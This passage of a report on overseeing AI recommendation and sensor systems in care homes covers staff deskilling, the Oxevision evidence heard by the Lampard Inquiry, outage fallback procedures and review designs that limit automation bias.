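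| Caseload figures | More cases than one person could review in a shift | Reduce the caseload, or state in writing which recommendations nobody checks |
| Business case and vendor contract | Savings that depend on staff accepting the output | Recalculate the savings on the assumption that staff will reject some recommendations |
| Resignation letters and unusual shift codes | People who left over staffing, or extra carers recorded as trainees | Interview those involved, and let managers record the real reason for an extra shift |

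A manager can also pressure staff in conversation, which leaves no written record. An inspector could ask several night staff, separately, what happened the last time one of them changed a recommendation. If they describe a telling-off, or cannot remember anyone changing one, she should ask to see the last month of recommendations and go through a few with the people who accepted them.

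## Keeping staff able to observe and act without the system

Staff who know a resident only through the software have no basis for disagreeing with it, even if their manager has removed every target that discourages overrides. The nurse who saw a red patch on a resident's heel had reason to reject the recommendation for fewer night checks. She would not have had that reason if the home had already dropped the morning skin check because it had sensors.

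Staff tend to lose the ability to observe and act without the system in stages. First, they make fewer observations of their own. A carer who used to look in on 20 residents at midnight now watches 20 green squares on a tablet and visits the two residents whose squares turn amber. She can still recognise when a resident is becoming unwell, but she sees fewer residents. After a year or two she is slower to recognise the signs, and carers who joined after the sensors were installed never learned them.

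The home then loses staff. Three rounds of 60 residents, at three minutes each, take nine hours a night. If the sensors let the home manage with one round, it saves six hours, and a manager with a tight budget will be tempted to cut most of a carer's shift. The home can restart the other rounds quickly only if it still has enough staff and they still have the skill, because training takes months and recruitment can take longer.

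### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but leave that operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The remaining tasks are usually to check that the automatic system works and take over when it doesn't.

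People whose only jobs are to monitor an automated system and take over when needed do both badly. They cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Their manual skills also fade without use, yet an operator usually takes over because something has gone wrong, when she needs more skill than on a normal day. She also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators in some plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

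Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated system rely on skills they learned before it existed, which their successors will not have. A care home's first year with new sensors may therefore go well partly because the nurses overseeing them have done night rounds for 20 years. Ten years later, the same product could be less safe even if the software has not changed.

She proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator where that was impractical. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

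The paper presents an argument with examples, but no measurements of how fast skills fade. Care work also differs from running a chemical plant, because carers still wash, feed and talk to residents every day, whatever software the home uses. Carers are most likely to lose skills for tasks that a system takes over almost entirely, such as checking on residents at night.

### Endoscopists after three months with AI

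The best-known measurement of this effect in medicine comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. After that, the date of the appointment determined whether the doctor had its help.

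The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study does not prove that AI made the doctors worse. The researchers did not assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. For example, the total number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

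The results with AI are also odd. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with AI, a higher rate than without it in the same months but lower than the 28.4% before it was introduced. If the AI helped and nothing else had changed, the rate should have risen. The doctors' own searching may have worsened by more than the AI could make up for, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could produce the same pattern.

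Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures, so the doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark something. That habit might disappear after a few days without the software, while a lost skill would need retraining. Researchers would have to follow doctors for longer, and compare them with similar doctors who never used AI, to tell whether they had lost skill or formed a habit. Searching a video for growths is also a narrower task than judging whether a resident looks unwell, so a care home should not expect a drop of the same size. The result is still a good reason for a home to record what its staff find on their own before it installs sensors, since it cannot collect that baseline later.

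### Oxevision and the checks beside it

An unusually detailed public record shows what happens when mental health wards in England use a monitoring system alongside human checks. The system, Oxevision, made by Oxehealth (now called LIO), uses a camera in a patient's room and software that estimates pulse and breathing rates from the video. It can also alert staff to a patient's location or activity, for instance when someone has left their bed or spent a long time in the bathroom. Staff lose practice in the same way whether such software follows fixed rules or learned from data.

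The system measures pulse and breathing only when a member of staff requests a spot check. The bathroom alert shows how long someone has been in there but not how they are. Staff can learn little about a patient's state of mind from a normal pulse. A nurse who goes into the room can see that the patient has been crying or has not touched his dinner, and can talk to him.

Ward staff already carried out observations, checking each patient at set intervals or staying with a high-risk patient all the time. North East London NHS Foundation Trust told its staff to continue these and described Oxevision as a "safety net" between them, according to the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence*. This role makes sense only while the observations continue. Suppose staff checks and the sensor each miss one emergency in ten, independently of each other. Together they miss one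 in a hundred. If staff begin to rely on the sensor and stop going to look, the ward will miss one in ten, the same as with staff checks alone.

In its 2021 safety assessment, the trust considered a related danger, that a patient's location or activity would pose a risk and the user would not act on it. The trust judged this risk acceptable and found "no high-level risks". If staff can silence an alert from a desk, the record may look the same whether or not a nurse went to the room. A care home can prevent this by keeping each alert open until someone closes it at the bedside.

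### What the Lampard Inquiry is examining

The Lampard Inquiry is a statutory inquiry into about 2,000 deaths among psychiatric patients in Essex from 2000 to 2023, according to 1COR's *Essex mental health deaths* (2026). Much of that period came before wards had cameras such as Oxevision, so the figure is not a count of deaths linked to the system. The timetable for the inquiry's *October Public Hearings* (2025) lists evidence from Oxehealth, the Essex trust and Stop Oxevision, a group that campaigns against the system. In July 2026 the inquiry heard further evidence on Oxevision from other trusts and independent experts.

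Witnesses have given evidence to the inquiry, but the chair has not yet made her findings. Proving that staff relied on the screen in a particular case requires evidence from that case, such as the alert log, the observation sheet and the times people entered the room. A missed check would not show that the technology led staff to miss it, because staff also missed checks on wards without cameras.

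Counting staff visits would give better evidence of whether the system replaces in-person checks. Two statisticians from the University of Oxford, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, told the Lampard Inquiry (2026) that researchers could run a randomised trial of Oxevision. Donnelly said the trial's designers would have to consider whether patients with the system received fewer in-person checks. A trial that measured only injuries might find no difference even if staff had stopped going into the rooms.

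### The evidence of benefit

The inquiry gave the two statisticians 45 papers to assess. None reported a randomised trial of Oxevision on mental health wards. The main studies of patient safety compared incidents before and after installation.

| Setting and design | Reported result | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| One male psychiatric intensive care ward with 12 camera bedrooms, 12 months before and after | Fewer assaults, and less use of rapid sedation after assaults | No comparison ward; only 31 patients; two authors worked for Oxehealth |
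| Two dementia wards, 12 months before and 22 months after | Fewer falls at night and fewer visits to emergency departments | No comparison ward; one hospital |
| One male and one female ward, with comparison wards | 44% relative reduction in self-harm in bedrooms | Staff did not choose the wards at random; one trust; Oxehealth employees took part |
| Combined incident data from six trusts | Fewer safety incidents after installation | No formal test of whether the trusts' results were similar enough to combine |

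The 44% figure depends heavily on the comparison wards. On the wards with cameras, self-harm fell by 22%, which was not statistically significant. On the comparison wards it rose, by roughly 40% if calculated from the two published figures. The researchers combined the two changes, in effect assuming that self-harm would have risen just as much on the camera wards without the cameras. This method is legitimate when the wards are alike, but nobody explained the increase, and with so few wards it could have come from a handful of patients. Chua and colleagues criticised the calculation for exaggerating the effect, and Christodoulou told the inquiry that the criticism was fair.

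The journal published an earlier version of the six-trust study in 2023 and later retracted it. Some of its authors worked for Oxehealth. They had listed the company as their affiliation but not in the conflicts of interest section, so the anonymous reviewers never saw the connection. The lead author disagreed with the retraction. The 2026 version used more data. It describes a "promising association" and calls for studies with stronger controls.

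In 2024, Griffiths and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of surveillance technology on mental health wards and found too little evidence that it improves safety or reduces costs. A rapid review by the consultancy SQW for the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and care services in England, found that much of the evidence came either from organisations with an interest in the technology or from its opponents. Both reviews called for more evidence from patients.

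Donnelly and Christodoulou concluded that the research gives "only limited and cautious support" to Oxevision on these wards. Studies of how accurately the camera measures pulse and breathing do not show whether it benefits patients, because an accurate reading helps only if someone responds usefully. The weak evidence of benefit does not mean the system is harmful, and the results from the dementia wards, the setting closest to a care home, are worth testing properly.

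### Savings that come from observing less

The financial case for Oxevision relies on cutting staff time that also produces independent observations. Oxehealth funded economists at the York Health Economics Consortium to model the costs for different kinds of ward. The largest saving came from fewer hours of one-to-one observation, in which a member of staff stays with one patient.

For acute adult wards, the economists assumed that these observation hours would fall by 20%. The confidence interval ran from a 36% reduction to a 13% increase, so the hours may not have fallen at all. When the economists left the reduction out, the system no longer saved money. For psychiatric intensive care, they estimated that an average ward would save £72,000 a year, but only £1,140 without the reduction. The difference of about £70,900 would pay for roughly six and a half hours of staff time a day at the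 model's night rate of £30 an hour.

Observing patients less can be good for them. Oxford Health NHS Foundation Trust noted in its procedure that observations can disturb sleep and harm the relationship between patient and staff. Ending an observation benefits the patient if a clinician has decided that they no longer need someone beside them. The danger comes when a ward cuts observation hours because the cut was already in the budget. On the dementia wards, observation hours fell by 71% after the cameras were installed, but the hospital changed its policy during the study, so the researchers could not tell how much the cameras contributed.

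Under the York model, savings should leave safe staffing levels unchanged, for example by coming from less use of agency staff. That protects patients on an ordinary night. But if agency staff were the ones sitting with patients, the ward also needs a way to get them back when the cameras fail. A care home's business case should therefore state which rounds the software will replace and who would resume them.

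### What other trusts decided

The inquiry asked several trusts how they used Oxevision, to compare them with Essex. North East London began using it in a seclusion suite, where staff isolate a patient who may harm others, and extended it to bedrooms on 13 wards between March 2023 and mid-2024. The trust first told staff they did not need a patient's consent. It later changed its procedure so that the camera stayed off unless the patient agreed, except in seclusion and in rooms for people the police have detained in a mental health crisis.

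When the contract came up for renewal in 2025, the trust reviewed the system and recommended removing it from all bedrooms. The reviewers found too little evidence that it achieved its aims, doubted that patients had freely consented, and raised concerns about safety and its effect on personal care. They also recommended phasing it out of seclusion, but a paper in January 2026 advised keeping it there with stronger controls. The trust had approved the system in 2021 after a small pilot in a different kind of room, and did not review whether the results justified using it in bedrooms until four years later.

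East London NHS Foundation Trust uses Oxevision cameras only in seclusion, on 13 wards. It values them as an extra safeguard and a less intrusive way to take basic measurements. It also names the "ongoing need to guard against substitution for in-person observation" as a risk, which few buyers of such systems put in writing. South London and Maudsley stopped using the cameras when it closed the rooms that had them, and reported no problems.

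Oxford Health has instead expanded its use of the system, from six rooms in 2017 to an expected 25 of its 26 mental health wards with an installation due in June 2026. Patients must opt in, although staff can override this for someone who lacks the capacity to decide. The trust reported generally positive feedback from staff and patients, but it had suspended testing twice during the pilot and wanted more openness from the supplier. None of the four trusts' accounts, as the Lampard Inquiry summarises them, includes a measure of whether staff could still observe patients as well without the cameras.

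NHS England wrote to mental health providers about these systems in September 2023 and later published principles for digital technology on inpatient wards. Broadly, under these principles a trust should justify the technology for the individual patient, seek consent and keep staff engaging with patients in person. The CQC also has a brief guide to contactless monitoring for its inspectors. Even with guidance that cameras must not replace staff, each ward still has to check whether this has happened.

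Training could help staff stay able to observe and act without the system. The Lampard Inquiry has published a step-by-step presentation that Oxehealth prepared for people who train staff in Essex. East London requires staff to show that they are competent with the system before they use it. A care home could also require each carer to complete a night round without the system and have a senior nurse confirm her findings. The home would repeat this test every year, since a carer who passed it in her first month may have relied on the tablet since then.

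Usage data could help too. Oxehealth sent Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust weekly usage reports, which the Lampard Inquiry has also published. A home that buys a similar product can ask the vendor to report how long staff took to reach the room after each alert and how many alerts they closed without going there.

### When the supplier fails

Staff may have to manage without a system for much longer than a night. In August 2022 attackers broke into the network of Advanced, a company that supplied software to the NHS and care providers, and used ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. They got in through a customer account that lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password.

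The attack disrupted NHS 111, the phone line for urgent medical advice. Some mental health trusts could not use their patient records for weeks. Advanced's products for care homes and home-care agencies also went down, including software for records and rotas. In March 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, fined the company £3.07 million. The attackers had taken personal information about 79,404 people, including details of how to get into the homes of 890 people receiving care at home.

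Oxford Health was one of the trusts that lost their records. Its later report on the benefits of Oxevision says that the "loss of Trust clinical systems" hindered the analysis. The inquiry's summary does not name the cause, but the case shows how losing one system can leave an organisation less able to judge another.

Advanced's products were ordinary databases and scheduling tools, so the case concerns dependence on a supplier, not errors by AI. It also applies to AI, because a model that recommends care from a resident's records needs those records. If they stop updating, the model may stop too, which staff will notice, or it may carry on with last week's information, which is worse because staff may not notice. A home that buys its records, rota and sensors from one company can lose all of them together, so it should not keep its relief staff's phone numbers only in the rota software.

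### A fallback procedure for the example home

A fallback procedure is a written, rehearsed way of working for when the system is down or staff no longer trust it. In the example home, the nurse in charge can start it without asking anyone. She might do so because the tablets have gone blank, or because the system shows a resident asleep in bed when she has just met him in the corridor.

Staff can mistake a broken sensor for a quiet night, because they may get few or no alerts in either case. So at the start of each shift, a carer sets off a test alert in a different room. With two shifts a day, this covers all 60 rooms in a month. The tests will not catch every fault quickly, but they remind staff that a lack of alerts can mean a fault.

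The home prints a one-page summary for each resident at 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., so the paper is never more than 12 hours old, and locks the set in the nurses' office. Each page has the resident's photograph, room, allergies, and medicines with the times they are due. It also lists how many people it takes to move the resident, whether they can swallow safely, what their skin looked like at the last check, and how they usually behave at night. An agency carer who has never met the resident needs that last item most, because she cannot otherwise tell whether their confusion is new.

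A home needs to calculate how many staff an outage requires. Suppose that 12 residents need a check every hour during an outage and the other 48 need one every four hours. At three minutes a check, each group takes 36 minutes an hour, for a total of 72. If three people work at night and their usual tasks fill 80% of their time, they have only 36 spare minutes an hour in total. They could do half the checks, or do them all and leave residents waiting for the toilet. The home needs a fourth person, who should live close enough to arrive within an hour. Until that person arrives, the staff check the 12 high-risk residents first, which takes all their spare time.

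To keep staff in practice, the home follows Bainbridge's advice and has them do some work by hand every night. One carer visits 12 residents without first looking at the system's output and writes down what she finds. She and the nurse then compare her notes with the screen. The visits take 36 minutes, not counting the comparison, and cover every resident once every five nights. Once a week she takes a newer colleague with her. She does not wake people who are sleeping normally, so staff check skin and mobility on a similar round in the morning.

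These rounds also find errors of omission. If one resident in 100 has a problem that the sensors missed, and the carer notices it whenever she visits, she will find one about every eight nights. At £30 an hour, the night rounds cost about £6,600 a year. The rounds are a form of care, since someone visits the resident, though a manager could reasonably ask whether the money would do more good as extra care.

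Four times a year, the home rehearses an outage for two hours on one floor. The staff there work from paper while a nurse who is not taking part watches the live system and steps in if a resident needs help. She times how long staff take to find the printed summaries and finish the first round, and counts the checks they miss. The first rehearsal can be on a weekday afternoon, but later ones have to include nights and agency staff. Once a year the home rehearses for a full shift, because two hours is too short to show what happens when the summaries go out of date.

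If a real outage lasts beyond the first day, staff update the summaries by hand at each handover. When the system returns, someone who is not caring for residents enters the paper notes. Any AI agent stays switched off until that person has finished, because it may otherwise act on the old version of a care plan that staff changed on paper a week earlier.

An inspector can look for the following signs that the procedure would fail.

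| Part of the procedure | Sign that it would fail |
|---|---|
| Noticing a failure | Staff learned of the last outage from the vendor, or after a resident fell |
| Paper summaries | The set is from last week, or an agency carer cannot find it |
| The fourth person | She is also on call for another home, or has never come in at night |
| Rounds without the system | The notes never differ from the screen, or every entry has the same time |
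| Rehearsals | They always take place at 2 p.m. with the manager in the building |
| Staffing budget | It counts hours that the sensors save but sets nothing aside for an outage |

If the home cannot find a fourth person to call in, it should keep enough staff on every night shift to check all 60 residents, and use the sensors only to supplement those rounds. Otherwise, on the first night of an outage, the three people on duty would have time to check only the 12 high-risk residents.

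## Designing the review so that the reviewer judges independently

A nurse who checked a resident that morning may not use what she knows if she reads the software's recommendation first. She sees "one visit tonight", thinks of reasons one visit might be enough, and accepts the recommendation. If she had first had to enter how many visits she thought the resident needed, she might have remembered the red heel she saw that morning. A care home that buys such software can specify the order of the screens and the questions on them.

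### Judging first

The most direct design hides the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded what she would do. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, suggests this order for non-urgent work in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a detailed version for accountants, who record a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100% before the AI's panel opens.

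Recording reviewers' own assessments before they see the software's makes it possible to measure how much the software influences them. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Auditors can't tell from this figure whether officers agreed with the system or deferred to it. If officers had recorded their own assessments first, the auditors could have counted how often they dropped them after seeing the system's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, measures this influence as the shift from a person's unaided estimate towards the AI's prediction.

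It is less certain that judging first leads to better final decisions. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all wrote down their own answers first, yet they still gave up 17 of 48 correct ones when the model was wrong. Conversely, a nurse can defend a poor first answer because she has committed to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* treats this as an open question. A first judgement also depends on the information behind it, so the screen should show recent facts about the resident before asking for one.

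The request for a reviewer's judgment must not reveal what the software recommended. If a care home asks the nurse for her view on night staffing only when the software has proposed a cut, she knows from being asked what it proposed. The home should therefore ask her every afternoon, whether or not there is a proposed cut.

Having the reviewer judge a case on screen before seeing the AI's recommendation does not suit emergencies. When a sensor marks a fall alert as low priority, the carer should go and look, and base her own judgement on what she finds in the room.

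### Making people think before they accept

Judging a case before seeing the AI's recommendation is one kind of cognitive forcing, which adds steps to an interface to make people think before they decide. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three kinds in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

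When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the ingredient it named 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. Among people given one of the three forcing designs, these figures were 48% and 27%. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a short wait. People without AI picked the right ingredient for the same meals 49% of the time. Those who answered first were presumably right about as often before they saw the suggestion, so many must have abandoned a correct answer.

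Forcing did not improve results overall. Participants picked the right ingredient in 57% of all meals with forcing and 56% without it. They did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, so they must have done worse when it was right, by about 5 percentage points on a rough calculation from the published averages. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the same trade-off.

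The 5-point loss could be due to chance, but a loss of that size would matter in a care home, where nearly all recommendations are right. Suppose forcing raises accuracy by 19 points on the 2% of recommendations that are wrong and lowers it by 5 points on the other 98%. It would then cause about 13 new mistakes for every error it prevented. That isn't worthwhile for laundry runs, but it may be for the 20 dangerous recommendations if the new mistakes are mostly unnecessary night checks and some of the prevented errors would have led to broken hips. A home should therefore use forcing only where missing an error is far worse than rejecting good advice.

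Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for designs without forcing. Those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a care home that lets staff choose the screen they like best may end up with the least protective one. Forcing may also help some staff more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort got the whole task right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For everyone else, the figures were 6% and 3%, and the difference was not significant.

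Later studies of forcing designs are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs did not improve decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also reports mixed results from de Jong and colleagues (2025), who withheld part of the AI's explanation so that people had to work out the rest. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 review of how people use language models in decisions, notes that forcing may worsen automation bias in some settings.

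The wording of the review step matters too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 214 people reviewed AI plans for pieces of writing and the drafts that followed from them. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error. One group had to identify what each step of the plan assumed, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no extra questions. The people who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, significantly fewer than those who answered the what-if questions. But they did not do significantly better than people with no extra questions, so the experiment gives stronger evidence for choosing one type of question over the other than for adding questions at all. Participants rated the what-if questions as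 more helpful, even though people who answered them accepted more flawed plans. A manager could use the assumptions question on an AI agent's plan for filling a shift, for example by asking whether the plan assumes that everyone it will message can work nights.

A reminder to check is not enough. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid. The aid gave six wrong instructions. The students could have detected these from gauges they knew were always accurate, but on average they followed more than three. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did telling the students in training that they must verify. Training that described errors of omission and commission reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but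 they still missed as many events that the aid failed to report.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations can make overseers more likely to trust a wrong recommendation, although vendors often offer them to help overseers spot mistakes. An earlier section described physicians who gave up correct answers more often when a model's citations looked convincing. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictitious patients, some with recommendations from a machine-learning model. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. *Who Does What?* cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

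Explanations can help when they make an error easier to find. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* suggests that people are more likely to engage with an explanation if checking it takes less effort than working out the answer themselves, and if they gain something from being right. A nurse can't check a vague statement like "low predicted care demand". But if the screen shows "no resident needs two carers tonight", she can see at once that it is wrong, because she helped a colleague turn the woman in room 14 an hour ago.

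*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that even forcing designs usually explain only the machine's own recommendation. It proposes helping people test their own hypotheses instead. For night staffing, the screen could show the evidence for three carers beside the evidence for two. The nurse would have more to read, but she would not have to make the case for three on her own.

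A confidence score has a similar weakness. One group in the Buçinca experiment saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was low, and did no better than people who saw only the explanation. The EDPS nevertheless recommends confidence scores, which can be useful if accurate. If the software marks 50 recommendations as 90% certain, about 45 should be right, and a home can check this from its own records. But a score reflects only the data the software has. The software can give tonight's staffing recommendation a score of 95% because nobody has entered the resident's return from hospital. It would help the nurse more to see that the software last updated its records at 6 a.m.

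Phrasing the output as an observation rather than an instruction may also help. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants read summaries of eight calls to a crisis line and chose between medical help and the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in each call. Without AI, participants treated the groups alike. When a biased AI gave instructions, they chose the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased. A care home's software could report "fewer call bells than usual this week" instead of "cut one carer". However, a busy nurse may overlook a correct flag.

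### Reasons for accepting as well as overriding

An earlier section proposed that staff write one line for each dangerous recommendation, whether they accept or reject it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) supports making acceptance and rejection take equal effort. In its experiment, 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. When they had to correct each error they flagged, they engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions.

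Rejecting a recommendation can take extra work beyond filling in a form. If a nurse who rejects a rota has to draw up a new one, accepting is still much easier, even if she has to write one line of text either way. She should be able to reject the rota by entering "three carers" and leave someone else to find the third.

The nurse's written reason should contain a fact about the resident or the shift. "Clinically appropriate" fits any recommendation, while "ate all her lunch, walked to the lounge, no new redness at 2 p.m." shows what the nurse looked at. Drop-down menus save time but let her select a reason even if she had none. Having a language model draft the reason is worse, because it can produce a different, plausible sentence each time even if she has checked nothing.

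Reviewers may also check more if they are told that they will have to justify their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of omission and commission in a flight simulation when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result with 52 students in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

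Professionals may respond differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in *Automation Bias* and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more, but they may simply have been more careful people. Experienced nurses, who answer for their work every day, may resemble the pilots more than the students.

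Accountability also has drawbacks. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, an experiment with 40 people who worked with an AI agent, those who expected to justify their strategy took longer. Scrutiny can also make people reject good advice because they want to look competent. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) studied how workers' concern for their image affects their use of AI. Its treatment group followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. These workers knew the AI was right 85% of the time, but the answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time.

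The manager should ask how a nurse reached her decision, not whether she agreed with the software. Once a week, the manager could spend ten minutes going through a randomly chosen review with the nurse, selecting accepted and overridden recommendations equally often. If the manager discusses only overrides, staff may learn to avoid them. This may have happened at naviHealth, where coordinators who repeatedly tried to extend patients' stays faced questions about retraining.

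### A second reviewer who cannot see the first answer

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on individuals. The EDPS's 2025 paper describes two ways to arrange this. A colleague can confirm or challenge the first person's decision, or both can assess the case without knowing each other's view.

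In theory, two reviewers catch more errors when they assess a recommendation separately. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of errors, and either can stop a recommendation. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. If the second reviewer can see the first one's answer and simply agrees half the time, they catch only 72%. If both rely on the same outdated care plan, they may miss the same errors, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. It therefore helps if one reviewer visits the resident while the other reads the notes. Two reviewers will also raise more needless objections than one, so the home will spend more time resolving disagreements.

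Adding a second person does not necessarily make a review safer. In the NASA study, half of the crews had a second member who shared responsibility for monitoring the instruments. These crews made as many errors as people working alone. The second member also had 75 multiplication problems to do, much as a second nurse might have a medication round. Skitka also cites research by Harkins and Szymanski (1989), in which people in three-person groups made more than twice as many errors on a vigilance task as they did alone. People may make less effort when they think someone else is also monitoring. Separate assessments, in which each person has to produce an answer under her own name, may reduce the problem, but these studies did not test them, and a home should not count on catching 84% of errors.

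The EDPS recommends a documented tie-break for when reviewers disagree, and a record of how often they do. In the example home, a nurse and the manager review discharges and other lasting changes together. Each would first record a view without seeing the software's answer or the other's view. If they still disagreed after talking, the resident's existing care would continue until a senior clinician from outside the home had looked at the case.

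### The time budget

Checking all 200 daily recommendations for even three minutes each would take the example home ten hours a day. The design above takes longer per recommendation, so the home has time to use it only for the 20 dangerous ones. These take two hours at an average of six minutes each. Review times vary widely, as a carer may need two minutes to look in on a resident, while reviewing a proposed discharge takes half an hour.

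The home also reviews a random sample of the other 180 to find out what it is missing. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate, which here would be 18 recommendations a day.

| Review | Number per day | Minutes each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next few minutes | 6 | 2 | 12 minutes |
| Coming shift | 12 | 4 | 48 minutes |
| Lasting changes | 2 | 30 | 1 hour |
| All dangerous recommendations | 20 | 6 on average | 2 hours |
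| Separate second opinion on lasting changes | 2 | 15 | 30 minutes |
| Random sample of the other 180 | 18 | 3 | 54 minutes |
| Total | | | 3 hours 24 minutes |

At £30 an hour, this costs about £37,000 a year, compared with about £110,000 for spending three minutes checking every recommendation. The business case for the software should include this cost. If the home has only two hours a day for review, it can check the dangerous recommendations but has no time for second opinions or the sample.

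The sample protects few residents directly. At an error rate of 2%, the 180 recommendations contain 3.6 errors a day, and the sample includes about one every three days. The EDPS points out that reviewers may find these errors only after they have caused harm, and that the sample doesn't protect people outside it. Its main use is to reveal changes in the error rate. In a month, the home would review 540 of these recommendations and expect about 11 errors, though the number could range from about 5 to 17 by chance. If staff found 30, something would have gone wrong with the software. They may also find a recommendation that could have seriously hurt someone, which would mean the home had sorted that type of recommendation wrongly.

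The home should draw the sample from every type of recommendation and check that it includes residents with dementia and those who speak little English, in case the software does worse for them. The reviewers should judge these cases too before they see the software's recommendation, because otherwise the sample would mostly measure how persuasive the software is.

Staff can use these hours for review only if they are free from other work. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum number of reviews per shift and no other tasks while people oversee a system. A care home can rarely spare a nurse for a whole shift, but a colleague can carry her phone and answer call bells for 20 minutes while she works through the afternoon's recommendations. A senior carer can review the sample during the day. If an update doubles the number of dangerous recommendations, the home needs to add two hours or switch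 off some types of recommendation. Otherwise, staff will have three minutes to review each dangerous recommendation instead of six.

### One review from start to finish

At 4 p.m. the software recommends cutting tonight's shift from three carers to two. The nurse in charge has until 7 p.m. to call the agency. She opens the review at 4.30 p.m., while a colleague covers the floor.

| Minutes | What the nurse sees | What she does | What the system records |
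|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Changes since last night, such as falls, new skin damage and returns from hospital, but no recommendation | Reads the list, then phones the carer upstairs about the woman in room 14, who came back from hospital today | The time she opened the review and the facts it showed |
| 2 to 2½ | Three blank fields, for the number of carers, the main reason and how sure she is | Enters "3", "room 14 needs two people to turn her every three hours" and "85%" | Her first judgement, which she can no longer edit |
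| 2½ to 3 | The recommendation of two carers, the reason ("few call bells on 12 of the last 14 nights") and the time of the latest data, 6 a.m. | Notices that the data is older than the return from hospital | The time the recommendation appeared |
| 3 to 3½ | The question "What does this recommendation assume about tonight?" | Writes "that nobody needs two carers at once, which is wrong" | Her answer |
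| 3½ to 4 | Buttons for two carers, three carers and another number, all the same size and colour, and one line for a reason | Chooses three and gives the reason | Her decision beside the original recommendation, with her name and the time |

The last screen has no preselected option, because if "accept" were preselected, the nurse could accept the recommendation just by pressing "next". The screen also omits the cost of the third carer. The manager needs that figure for her budget, but showing it beside the buttons would give the nurse a reason to accept that has nothing to do with the residents.

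The review ends only when someone has filled the shift. The system keeps the third place on the rota open and alerts the on-call manager if nobody has taken it by 6 p.m. The next morning, the night carers note whether they needed three people. After 50 such notes, the nurse and the manager will know whether she tends to ask for too many carers, though a single quiet night would not prove her wrong.

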